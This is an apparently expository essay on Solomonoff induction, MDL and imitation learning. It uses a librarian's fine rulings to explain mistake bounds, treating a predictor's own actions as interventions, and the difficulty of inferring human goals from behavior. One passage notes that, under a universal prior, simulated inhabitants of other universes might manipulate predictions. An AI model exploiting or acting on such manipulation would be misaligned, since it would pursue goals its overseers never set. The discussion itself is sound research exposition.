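Suppose someone guesses by running only the shortest consistent program. Each mistake eliminates that program but may eliminate no other. If the program for the librarian's real policy has K bits, then by the Kraft inequality at most 2ᴷ programs, including that one, are as short or shorter, so the guesser makes at most 2ᴷ − 1 mistakes. For a 30-bit policy that limit is more than a billion, compared with 30 for the mixture.

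*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* derives a limit of about 2ᴷ wrong decisions in the same way for an agent that chooses actions for reward. The halving argument fails for this agent because the quantities it compares need not add up to 1. The paper gives no example in which the agent makes that many wrong decisions, and conjectures that a limit proportional to K exists.

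Poland and Hutter do have an example for prediction from a single program. In the library version, there are 1,024 possible policies of 10 bits each. One waives every fine, and this is the policy the librarian follows. The other 1,023 waive fines until they switch permanently to charging, each at a different request. Before each of the first 1,023 requests, exactly one of the remaining policies predicts a charge, and it is as short as the true one. A predictor that breaks ties badly will choose it every time and make 1,023 mistakes in a row. If the true policy were one bit longer than the others, these would be plain errors rather than the result of unlucky ties.

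The mixture does well on the same policies because nearly all of them predict a waiver at any given request. It gives a charge a probability of 1/1,024 at the first request, 1/1,023 at the second, and so on up to 1/2. These probabilities add up to about 6.5, just below the limit of 10 ln 2, which is about 6.9.

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described a universal machine on which prediction by the shortest program can make 2⁶⁴ − 2 errors on the sequence 0, 0, 0, …. All but two of the 64-bit strings are programs for a run of 0s that changes to a 1 at some point. One of the other two is a program for 0s for ever. The last switches the machine over to an ordinary universal machine, so every ordinary program still runs and is only 64 bits longer.

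This predictor, which replaces M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)), gives the correct symbol the full score of 1 at all but Km steps, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. But it may also give a wrong symbol a score of 1. The shortest program for the record followed by a waiver can be exactly as long as the shortest program for the record followed by a charge, and the scores need not add up to 1. Hutter proves that the scores of the wrong symbols total at most 2^Km. He also proves a limit proportional to Km³, but its constant depends on the machine and can be exponentially large.

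When the rulings are noisy, following a single program with fixed outputs can fail altogether, so it makes more sense to follow a single probability rule. Minimum description length (MDL) prediction selects the rule that gives the record the smallest two-part description length. The static version uses that rule's probabilities to predict the next ruling. The dynamic version finds the best rule for the record followed by a waiver and the best rule for the record followed by a charge, then compares the two description lengths.

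Poland and Hutter prove that both versions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1 if the true rule is among the candidates. Their limits on the summed squared error, counting both rulings, are 21 × 2ᴷ for the static version and 8 × 2ᴷ for the dynamic one, compared with K ln 2 for the mixture. Rescaling the dynamic version so that its probabilities add up to 1 gives a limit of 2ᴷ + K ln 2. The K ln 2 term comes from the same dominance argument as before. Rescaling adds the 2ᴷ term because the weights of the best descriptions for the two continuations can add up to more than the weight of the best description for the record.

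The exponential limit can be accurate even when all the candidates are coins. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, a fair coin produces the data, and the candidates are that coin and N biased coins whose biases shrink towards zero, all with equal weight. MDL's total squared error in predicting heads is at least (N − 4)/84. With a million biased coins that is about 11,900, while the mixture's total is at most 6.9. Poland and Hutter still consider this case tolerable, because the error at step n falls like 1/n for a very long time. With the 1,024 policies, the error stays large for about 2ᴷ steps and then vanishes, which is much worse for anyone relying on the predictions.

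The gap is therefore serious when many rivals are at least as short as the true program and fail one at a time. Most programming languages would not produce this gap for the librarian who waives every fine, because "waive every fine" is shorter than "waive fines up to request 617, then charge", which has to include the number. Hutter does not claim that the shortest program fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he left open how quickly it converges on natural machines. Poland and Hutter also cite proofs that MDL errors fall quickly for independent, identically distributed data if the prior gives complex rules little enough weight.

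The shortest program can even make fewer mistakes than the mixture on a particular record. Once the program for the real policy is the shortest one consistent with the record, following it leads to no more mistakes, while enough longer programs can still outweigh it in the mixture. But nobody can tell from the record that the shortest program is the right one, and the mixture's limit of K mistakes holds whether or not anyone knows.

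### When the mistakes come and what they cost

A limit on the total number of mistakes does not restrict when they happen. Suppose the librarian applies a 30-bit rule for ten years and then receives a new 200-bit policy from head office. The whole history, including the date of the change, takes perhaps 250 bits to describe. The predictor could make a few mistakes in the first month, be right for ten years, and then make up to about 200 more. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, for a deterministic sequence, the probability of the wrong symbol at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but these exceptions can come at any time.

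We can tighten the limit by applying the halving argument from the present onwards. If the true program has posterior weight w, the predictor will make at most log₂(1/w) further mistakes. In the 40-decision example, it will make no further mistakes if rule A is the real policy, at most 5 if rule B is, and at most 12 if the librarian is about to reverse A. We can't tell which of these limits applies without knowing the true program.

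Rathmanner and Hutter report a related limit for probability rules. The total expected future error, by a measure similar to squared error, is at most (K(μ | record) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where n is the length of the record. In their example, a sequence repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits, and the limit starts at about a million errors. After one copy of the image, the limit is very small because a short program can produce the rest by copying. Ten years of old rulings, by contrast, would hardly shorten the description of the new head-office policy, so they would hardly lower the limit. The result replaces the assumption that the future resembles the past with a measure of how far it does, but calculating that measure requires knowing μ.

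The limits also count every mistake equally. If most requests concern a fine of 50p and a few concern a lost manuscript worth £500, all 30 mistakes could be about manuscripts, at a cost of £15,000. Poland and Hutter prove limits for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that change from one request to the next. Applying them here requires dividing every loss by the largest possible loss, so the limit in pounds grows in proportion to that largest loss.

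### When the record is shorter than the program

Suppose the librarian's real policy takes 1,000 bits and the record contains 200 rulings. The limit of 1,000 mistakes then guarantees nothing, because the predictor could get all 200 rulings wrong without exceeding it. Solomonoff's limit doesn't help either, because it allows a summed squared error of 347, while giving every ruling a probability of one half would produce an error of only 50.

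A guarantee that beats tossing a coin requires more than 2,000 rulings, and a guarantee of 95% correct guesses requires 20,000. Learning from the first 200 rulings doesn't reduce these numbers much. A lookup table of about 220 bits fits those rulings, so M(record) is at least 2⁻²²⁰, and the posterior weight of the 1,000-bit program is at most 2⁻⁷⁸⁰. The limit on further mistakes is therefore at least 780.

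A short approximate rule lowers the limit on mistakes a little, because M dominates every computable rule, not only the true one. Suppose a 30-bit probability rule gives the librarian's usual answer a probability of 90%, and that answer is right in 180 of the 200 cases. The rule and its exceptions take about 30 + 94 = 124 bits, and each mistake by the predictor uses up at least one bit, so it makes at most 124 mistakes. That limit is below 200 but still above the 100 mistakes expected from flipping a coin.

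The predictor may do far better than any of these figures. If the simple rule is also by far the shortest, it will dominate the mixture and the predictor will be right about 90% of the time. But the general theorems don't establish this, because it depends on which programs fit this record and how long they are.

### Predictions that nobody corrects

The guarantees apply only to records that the librarian's policy could produce. If someone changes an old ruling to one that a deterministic librarian would never have made, μ gives the altered record a probability of zero. The dominance inequality then shows only that M is at least zero, and the program for the real policy is no longer consistent with the record. A question such as "how would the librarian rule today after charging all those borrowers last year?" has the same problem if the librarian would never have charged them. With a noisy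 librarian, an improbable record can lead to very poor predictions without much effect on the theorem's average, because a record with a probability of one in a million contributes only a millionth of its error.

The librarian also has to keep making rulings, because the halving argument relies on a real ruling after each guess to remove the programs that were wrong. Suppose the librarian retires after 200 rulings and the library lets the predictor decide. If the predictor wrongly charges borrowers who were in hospital, no ruling arrives to eliminate the programs responsible, and it can make the same mistake on the thousandth request of this kind as on the first. Adding the predictor's own decisions to the record would make this worse, since it would eliminate the programs that disagree with them, including the correct one. With a 30-bit policy, the librarian would have had to correct the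 predictor at most 30 times, but without those corrections the number of wrong decisions has no limit.

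## Predicting the decisions without having to predict the situations

The limit of K mistakes applies when the programs receive the librarian's requests as input. In its basic form, however, the universal prior requires a program to print the requests as well as the decisions. The borrowers supply the requests, so the predictor doesn't need to predict them, and they may follow no rule.

### Three ways to set up the prior

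Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), calls the general problem "operator induction". Given some pairs of questions and answers, the task is to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a new question. Each question might be a description of a mushroom, and its answer whether the mushroom is edible.

His first solution uses one prior over whole pairs. It compares the probability of the record plus "this request, waived" with the probability of the record plus "this request, charged". This is close to using one prior over the interleaved stream, except that the order of the pairs doesn't matter.

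His second solution uses a prior over functions from question to answer. Each function O gives a probability O(d|s) to ruling d on request s, and has a prior weight of about 2^(−ℓ(O)), where ℓ(O) is the length of its shortest description. The probability of a waiver on the new request is then proportional to

sum over O of 2^(−ℓ(O)) × O(d₁|s₁) × … × O(dₙ|sₙ) × O(waive|sₙ₊₁).

The probabilities of the requests do not appear in this formula. Solomonoff's convergence bound also holds here, so the expected total squared error is at most k ln 2, where k is the length of the true function's description. The function has to cover every question people ask. In Solomonoff's example, someone who has asked only about algebra starts asking about linguistics, which makes k much larger and allows many new errors.

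The other option is a prior over programs that receive the requests one at a time and print a ruling after each. AIXI's models of its environment have this form with the roles reversed. They receive the agent's actions as input, and their weights depend only on how well they predict the observations that follow.

Such a program can use everything that has happened so far, so it can treat identical requests differently, which a function can't do. A function can't represent "waive each borrower's first fine" unless the request includes the borrower's history, or reverse its rulings from decision 41 onwards unless the request includes a date or a decision number. A prior over functions therefore excludes many of the switching programs, but it also excludes the true policy if the librarian changes course without any sign of it in the requests.

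### How a good model of the requests can favour a bad rule

Solomonoff remarks that the prior over pairs seems to do more work than necessary, because it captures regularities in the questions that the predictor doesn't need. This extra work can also make the predictions worse.

Suppose many borrowers are pupils, so the school terms affect the number of requests and the excuses borrowers give. A program that predicts the requests well contains the dates of the terms, which take 60 bits. Rule A from the earlier example takes 30 bits and matches all 40 rulings. Rule C, "waive in term time and charge in the holidays", matches only 36.

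With one prior over the interleaved stream, the leading programs already contain the term dates, so adding rule C takes only 5 more bits. Correcting its four errors takes about 22, for a total of 27 bits, compared with 30 for rule A. C therefore has eight times A's weight, and if the two rules disagree about request 41, the predictor gives C's ruling a probability of about 80%. If the programs receive the requests as input, however, rule C has to include the term dates. It then takes 87 bits, and A has 2⁵⁷ times its weight.

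The distortion in this example is temporary. Adding rule A to a program for the requests takes 30 bits, so C starts with an advantage of at most 25 bits, and the bits needed to correct its errors use that up. If C keeps getting one ruling in ten wrong, A will have more weight by ruling 50.

Modelling the requests can also help. If borrowers know that the librarian never accepts a certain excuse, they stop offering it, and a predictor with a prior over the whole stream can learn about the policy from the excuse's absence. The other two priors do not use this evidence.

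### Patterns in selected bits

If the requests come from a computable probability rule, Solomonoff's theorem applies to the interleaved stream of requests and decisions, and K includes the complexity of the borrowers' behavior as well as the librarian's. Requests chosen by coin tosses would meet this condition. But real requests depend on the illnesses, quarrels and holidays of a town, and may not follow any such rule.

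Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied this case in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. In their simplest example, the bits in odd positions are arbitrary and each even bit copies the one before it. The even bits are easy to predict, but after six years of work by experts, nobody had proved that a predictor based on the universal prior would learn to predict them. Their practical example is character recognition, where the stream consists of images of characters, each followed by its label. The labels follow a fairly simple rule given the images, but the images themselves may not.

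Their theorem concerns a computable function f that reads the stream so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f always halts and makes infinitely many predictions on the actual stream, all of them correct, then the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where f predicts. In the library, f computes each ruling from the librarian's policy and abstains during the requests, about which the theorem assumes nothing.

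The normalised probability of a waiver, with the stopped programs left out, is

M(record, waive) / [M(record, waive) + M(record, charge)].

There are other ways to normalise M, but Solomonoff chose this one because it makes the probability of every record as large as possible relative to M, which gives a tighter error bound.

The proof limits the weight of the programs that predict the wrong ruling. Lattimore and colleagues take every program whose output contradicts f at some point and cut off its output just after the first contradiction, which a machine can find because f always halts. The coding theorem doesn't hold for growing sequences, but it applies to these shortened programs because each prints only one finite string.

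Let x be the record followed by the correct ruling. By the coding theorem, the programs that print the record followed by the wrong ruling have total weight at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of that string. Flipping the last bit changes the complexity by at most a constant, so the wrong-ruling programs also have weight at most a constant times m(x), the weight of the programs that print x and halt. The programs that predict the correct ruling have weight M(x). In unpublished work from 2010, Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showed that m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence, so the wrong ruling's share of the weight also tends to zero.

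Without normalisation, the predictor's probabilities can fail to converge even on the copied bits. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues construct a string after which almost all the weight belongs to programs that have stopped. They choose a number n, start with the empty string, and approximate M from below. Whenever the weight of one continuation exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, they extend the string with the other bit. Each extension discards at least 2⁻ⁿ of the weight, so the process ends at a string z whose two continuations weigh at most 2⁻ⁿ each.

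But z itself has weight at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because a program that contains n can carry out the same process. For n = 50, K(n) is at most about 11 bits plus a constant, so the probability that anything follows z is at most about 2⁻³⁸, up to a constant factor. Lattimore and colleagues then join many such strings and write every bit twice. Each even bit in the stream copies the one before it, but the unnormalised probability of the correct bit does not converge to 1, because programs that have stopped keep accounting for part of the weight.

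This failure has little practical effect. The probability of the correct bit stays above a fixed positive number. Normalisation also keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations, so the normalised and unnormalised predictors always favour the same ruling.

More seriously, the positive theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the predictor could make any finite number of mistakes before it converges. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total error may be at most a constant times the complexity of f, but they leave this open, along with the case of noisy rulings. They also suspect that the theorem fails if f can run forever instead of abstaining, though they prove that it holds for any f that halts at every point of the actual stream.

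If the programs receive the requests as input, the halving argument has none of these gaps for a deterministic librarian. But someone then has to mark which parts of the record are decisions, while the normalised predictor can find the pattern without those marks.

### When the predictor's own rulings join the record

So far the librarian has made every ruling in the record. Suppose the predictor now makes some of the rulings, and the library carries them out and adds them to the record.

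Two programs have equal weight. Under the first, a certain borrower is reliable, she returns 90% of her books on time, and the librarian waives 90% of her fines. Under the second, she is unreliable and both figures are 10%. If the librarian waives the borrower's next fine, the weight of the first program rises to 90%, and the probability that she returns her next book on time rises from 50% to 82%. This inference is sound because the librarian knows the borrower.

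Now suppose the predictor makes the ruling by drawing at random from its own probabilities, 50% for each option, and happens to draw a waiver. If it updates its weights as before, it again gives an 82% chance that the next book will be on time, although the random draw provides no evidence about the borrower. If it waives five of her fines before any of her new loans is due, the odds that she is reliable reach 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1. It would then take five late returns to bring the odds back to even.

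The predictor should treat its own waiver as an intervention, an action that comes from outside the programs, and not as evidence of whatever usually leads the librarian to waive a fine. The weights then stay at 50% each, and each program predicts what will happen after a waiver. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(on time | waive) is 82%, but P(on time | do(waive)) is 50%.

### Universal imitation

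Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a universal predictor that treats its own actions as interventions. Each hypothesis ν is a probability rule for the whole history, including the predictor's actions. Its posterior weight is proportional to

w(ν) × ν(o₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …,

where w(ν) is the prior weight, the a's are the predictor's own actions, and the o's are everything else, including the requests, the returned books and the librarian's rulings. A normal Bayesian update would also multiply by the probability that ν gave to each action, but Ortega leaves those factors out. To choose a ruling, the predictor averages the hypotheses' probabilities for the next ruling by posterior weight and draws from the result. (Ortega's mixture covers only hypotheses whose next-symbol probabilities a program can approximate from below, a smaller class than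 the one behind M.)

This rule prevents the false confidence in the example, but the predictor still needs a source of evidence about how to rule. If two hypotheses differ only in the rulings they recommend and expect the same responses from the world, those responses will never favour one over the other. In Ortega's protocol, the librarian therefore continues to rule on some requests. A coin toss, possibly biased, decides who rules on each one, and the predictor forms its probabilities without knowing the result. (Other imitators ask for help when they are unsure.)

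The standard of comparison is the ruling the librarian would have made. Let D be the relative entropy between the librarian's probabilities and the predictor's on a given request. Ortega proves that

expected sum of D over the predictor's turns ≤ r·K ln 2,

where 2^(−K) is the prior weight of the true rule for the world and r is an upper limit on the odds that the coin gives a request to the predictor. On the librarian's turns, the usual dominance argument limits the total to K ln 2. Since D depends only on what happened before the toss, the coin splits the expected total between the predictor and the librarian according to its odds.

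If the librarian's rulings are deterministic, the expected number of wrong rulings has the same limit. But K has to include the bits needed to describe the borrowers as well as the librarian, because the prior is again over the whole stream. If K is 500 bits and a fair coin decides whether the predictor handles each request, the limit is 347 wrong rulings. It rises to about 3,120 if the predictor handles nine requests in ten, and to about 34,300 if it handles 99 in 100.

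The proof also depends on how the library assigns the requests. If the librarian takes exactly the cases she already intends to waive, the predictor will see only waivers and learn to waive everything. If the predictor's requests arrive on blue forms and the librarian's on white ones, a program that follows the librarian on white forms and does something else on blue ones will fit the record perfectly. Ortega also notes that the bound does not guarantee safety, because it measures how closely the predictor matches its target, not what happens when someone carries out its decisions.

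### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hypotheses called "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates the weights of these universes on both. One practical reason the paper gives is that current AI models learn conditional probabilities from data and do not easily allow interventions.

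Their other reason is that agents of this kind can cooperate in situations where agents that treat their actions as interventions cannot. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player receives £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives £5 and the cooperator nothing. An agent that treats its choice as evidence concludes that the copy will choose the same way, so it expects £3 from cooperating and £1 from defecting. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the probabilities of the copy's choices fixed, so it expects more from defecting whatever those probabilities are.

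A player's choice is evidence about its copy's choice because the same program produces both. The predictor's random waiver has no such connection to the borrower's reliability. A hypothesis that correctly described the predictor would attribute the waiver to the random draw, so updating on the waiver would do no harm. The earlier error arose because both programs attributed every waiver to the librarian.

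Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions and its observations converge to the truth if the true universe, including the agent, has positive prior weight. This condition is difficult to meet with the ordinary universal prior, because an agent that plans with that prior is not computable, so the universe that contains it is not among the hypotheses. They therefore enlarge the class of hypotheses. One of their constructions uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same devices. They contrast their agents with Self-AIXI, an earlier design that keeps separate mixtures for its own policy and for the environment, and updates the environment mixture only on observations.

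Even when the condition holds, an agent that predicts its own actions correctly may be making the wrong decisions. A predictor that wrongly charges borrowers who were in hospital, and correctly predicts that it will keep doing so, satisfies the theorem. If the library wants the decisions the librarian would make, it has to exclude the predictor's decisions from the evidence, or at least record who made each one.

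## What the simplest program is when a person made the decisions

The earlier examples gave the librarian a policy of 30 or 1,000 bits. A real librarian's rulings come from her brain, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program that produces them or how that program works. It might contain nothing that resembles a library policy.

Christiano proposed to define what a person would decide in a hypothetical case by conditioning a universal prior on a record of the person's behavior, so his definition depends on what the simplest program that fits the record does. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the larger plan, in which a mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries in a specified environment, reflecting on what is good. It settles on a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and that function becomes the goal of an AI.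 The definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the result, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" exactly defines a number that nobody could count.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, presented the plan as, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would arrive at it.

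A few months earlier, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had raised a problem for any definition of this kind. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest specification of a person's behavior may consist mostly of that description and contain very little about the person.

### Four programs for one librarian

Suppose each request appears on a screen, the librarian decides, and she types 1 or 0 into a computer that stores the digit. The programs receive the requests as input and must output the stored digits. Four kinds of program could do this.

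A **rule of thumb** contains a short policy, such as "waive any fine under two pounds", and a list of exceptions.

A **mind model** contains whatever in the librarian's memory and habits affects her rulings. It doesn't need her whole brain, but it may need to include the fact that she used to be a nurse and believes hospital excuses.

A **person simulation** contains the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe, and an address. The address specifies where and when to find the librarian and which pattern of activity in her brain counts as a decision to waive.

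A **recorder simulation** contains the same physics, but its address locates the computer's memory and specifies which electrical states count as 1 and 0.

It may seem absurd that a simulation of the universe could be the short option. But program length does not depend on running time or on the size of what the program simulates. (A limit on running time would exclude such programs.) *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares several ways to predict what a person will type next. A program that simulates only the person's surroundings has to describe the state of the room and of the person. A program that simulates the Earth has to describe the Earth. A program that starts at the beginning of time may need only simple laws and a simple initial state, from which the Earth and the person follow. (The essay also considers programs that simulate other universes, whose inhabitants might manipulate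 the prediction.)

The address then accounts for much of the program's length. The observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists usually consider, and its history about 10⁶¹ of the smallest intervals of time, so picking out one point in space and time takes only a little over 800 bits. Specifying what to read at that point is harder. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, "pick out the typing" is probably a very complicated instruction.

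Christiano's argument assumes a deterministic universe. If the laws leave some events to chance, the program also has to specify the outcomes that led to this librarian, from the mutations in her ancestors to the chance events in her childhood. There may be so many of these outcomes that the mind model is far shorter than the program.

### How the shortest program changes as the record grows

The bit counts below are invented, since nobody knows the real lengths, and they assume deterministic physics. The rule of thumb matches 90% of the stored digits and the mind model matches 99%. The person simulation gets every decision right but matches 99.8% of the digits, because the librarian hits the wrong key once in 500 rulings. The recorder simulation matches every digit. As before, the entropy function gives the number of bits needed to encode the exceptions.

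| Program | Fixed length in bits | Extra bits per ruling | Total after 1,000 rulings | After 100,000 | After 400,000 | After 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 30 | 0.469 | 500 | 46,900 | 187,600 | 234,500 |
| Mind model | 10,000 | 0.081 | 10,100 | 18,100 | 42,300 | 50,400 |
| Person simulation | 30,000 | 0.021 | 30,000 | 32,100 | 38,300 | 40,400 |
| Recorder simulation | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

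The rule of thumb is the shortest up to about 25,700 rulings, the mind model from there to about 333,000, the person simulation from there to about 480,000, and the recorder simulation after that. If the librarian makes 50 rulings a day on 250 days a year, these changes come after about 2, 27 and 38 years. A richer record could make them come much sooner. One second of uncompressed CD audio has about 1.4 million bits, so a long program that accounts for even a small part of them can quickly save more bits than its length adds.

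Whatever the exact numbers, a short record favors programs with a low fixed length, and a long record favors programs that need few corrections. But the order of the two simulations depends entirely on my assumption that the recorder's address is 10,000 bits longer, and it could actually be the shorter one.

A stored digit is a single electrical state, while a decision may involve many neurons. If the recorder's address is shorter than the person's, the person simulation never has the most weight in the prediction.

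Only the typing errors distinguish the two simulations. The person simulation needs about 9 extra bits to encode each error, which cuts its weight relative to the recorder simulation by a factor of about 500. It needs only 0.003 extra bits for each correct entry. If the librarian corrected every error, the record would contain no evidence for one simulation over the other, and their relative weights would depend only on the lengths of their addresses.

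### What the four programs predict next

Suppose the librarian decides to waive the next fine but is about to hit the wrong key. The rule of thumb and the mind model treat typing errors as noise. The person simulation gives a stored 1 a probability of 99.8%, because it computes her decision and allows for the usual rate of slips. The recorder simulation predicts a 0, which matches the file but not her decision. The theorems limit mistakes about the entries in the record, so by their standard the recorder simulation makes the best prediction of the four.

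Suppose the computer develops a fault and stores 0 whatever the librarian types. The recorder simulation then predicts 0 every time, while the other three programs continue to predict her rulings. If the fault occurred during the recorded period and someone repaired it, the other three would need a clause such as "print 0 from request 400,000 to request 400,200", which takes about 40 bits. A single breakdown therefore favors the recorder simulation about as much as four or five typing errors do.

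The programs differ most on a request that could never arrive, such as one from a borrower who returned a book before borrowing it. The rule of thumb checks whether the fine is under two pounds and answers accordingly. The mind model computes what the librarian would say if someone showed her the request. Christiano's plan needs this second kind of answer, because no real person could spend centuries in the environment he describes.

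The simulations may not rule on the new request. A simulation of the real universe already contains the real requests, so it can ignore its input and print whatever ruling comes next in history. To use the input, it would need further instructions for finding the text on the librarian's screen and replacing it with the input. Those instructions make no difference to the recorded rulings, where the input and the simulated request are the same. If they take 5,000 bits, the program without them has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. That shorter program prints the ruling on the next ordinary request in history, even when its input is the request from the impossible borrower.

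A simulation could also use the requests to shorten its address. If the first request is detailed enough to be unique, the program can search simulated history for the place where that request arrives and read the rulings there. If a request never arrives anywhere in that history, the search never ends, so the program prints nothing and its weight becomes part of the missing probability.

Truly random requests would favor programs that read their input. Suppose the library uses a random event that the laws of physics leave open to choose between two requests, one that the librarian would waive and one that she would charge. A program that ignores the input needs one more bit per ruling to specify the outcome, so a version with 5,000 extra bits of instructions for reading the request matches it in length after 5,000 such rulings. An ordinary coin toss would not help in a deterministic universe,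 because the simulation would reproduce it. Random requests also don't settle the choice between the librarian and the recorder, since a program can put the new request on her simulated screen and still read the answer from the computer's memory.

### Which part of the data is the decision

In the library, someone has already decided that a keystroke counts as a ruling. Researchers face the same choice in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behavior. *IRL in General Environments* points out that work in this field often doesn't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or how to determine which actions were available. It argues that a system meant to learn human goals needs a way to identify those actions, and that even simple proposals for doing so have problems.

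Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots in a cockpit. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. Whether his blow is evidence about his values depends on the mental processes behind it, which the video doesn't show. A program that labels the blow as an action therefore relies on a contested assumption, which the algorithm cannot check because its data never includes those processes.

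More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. A program can predict every frame of the video without separating reflexes from choices, just as the recorder simulation can predict the record without separating rulings from slips. For the predictor to extend the librarian's decisions, someone has to specify what counts as a decision. A library could have her confirm each ruling aloud and discard those where her typed and spoken answers differ, but a program could still predict the matching keystrokes and sounds without representing what she decided.

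### Why perfect prediction leaves the goal open

Suppose we solved that problem and knew exactly how the librarian would rule on every possible request. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we still couldn't infer her goals, even with a preference for simple explanations.

A person can be described by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a choice of action in every state. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy, π, if p(R) = π.

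Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any policy, since a planner can ignore its reward function and always return that policy. The librarian may want to get books back, raise money or annoy the public, and for each goal there is a planner that produces the same rulings. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result about acting without knowing the reward function. Whatever someone does on the librarian's behalf, the loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

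Observing her in more settings doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a person's mistakes can be as systematic as her goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a few experiments to recover an agent's reward function as far as is theoretically possible. But Mindermann and Armstrong note that this approach relies on observing optimal policies.

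A preference for short programs seems the natural remedy, because it is how the universal prior avoids the even odds of the 256 tables of rulings. But three odd pairs are always about as short as the shortest compatible pair:

- The librarian has no goals, and her planner returns her policy whatever the reward function is.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to make exactly the rulings she makes. The reward is 1 for each of those rulings and 0 for any other.
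- She is perfectly irrational. She gets a reward of −1 for each ruling she makes and 0 for any other, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

The proof starts with the shortest compatible pair, (p, R). A program that contains this pair can apply p to R to get the policy π and then build any of the three odd pairs from π with a few simple operations. If the operations take at most c bits, each odd pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language "reasonable" if c is small. They concede that not all languages are reasonable, because one could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct pair.

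A similar step reverses the goal. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits. A librarian who wants books back and is fairly good at getting them is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants books lost and is equally bad at losing them.

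"About as simple" here means within c bits, and if c is 20, two such pairs can differ in weight by a factor of a million. The theorem therefore does not show that the correct pair has a low posterior weight. That would require the correct pair to be clearly longer than the odd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is.

Part of the support for this claim is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair has to imply the size of every such effect. But the policy already contains these effects, so the question is how many more bits it takes to label them as mistakes.

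Their evidence that the labels are partly arbitrary bears more directly on this question. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People have also disagreed about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Still, choosing among 1,000 equally reasonable pairs takes only ten bits, so the conjecture requires a great many independent choices like this. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that people have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality, but this is weak evidence because the laws of physics took about as long to find.

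One reply to the conjecture is that the correct pair may be a few bits shorter than the odd pairs. The odd pairs all contain the policy, and if the shortest way to write down the policy is to apply the correct planner to the correct reward function, each odd pair is the correct pair with something added. That would be the shortest way if human behavior came from a compact goal and a compact planner. But if the shortest program for the librarian's rulings is a simulation of physics with an address, it contains no separate goal or planner. The odd pairs then need only a short addition to that simulation, while the correct pair also has to specify which features of her brain are goals and which are mistakes.

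Another reply is that the same argument would count against simplicity in every science, since any theory has a twin with two minus signs that cancel, yet scientists use simplicity successfully. In most sciences the twins don't matter, because scientists make predictions with the whole theory and both versions predict the same thing. But someone who wants to help the librarian uses the reward function without the planner, so the sign matters. The reversed version also isn't always longer, since "choose the action with the highest reward" and "choose the action with the lowest reward" take about the same number of bits.

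Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows how assumptions about rationality can change the inferred goal. In it, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. After six days, a model in which she is rational apart from random noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. A model that allows for a tendency to overweight immediate unpleasantness never gives that a high probability.

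Even the assumption that a correct pair exists is questionable. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning and several common methods of training AI systems assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well.

The predictor can still get the librarian's rulings right. Every compatible pair produces the same policy, so their combined weight supports the same ruling on every request. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same distinction between describing people to predict them and describing them to find out what they want. In the discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, one participant asks why anyone who is certain of a person's policy would also need to be certain of that person's utility function.

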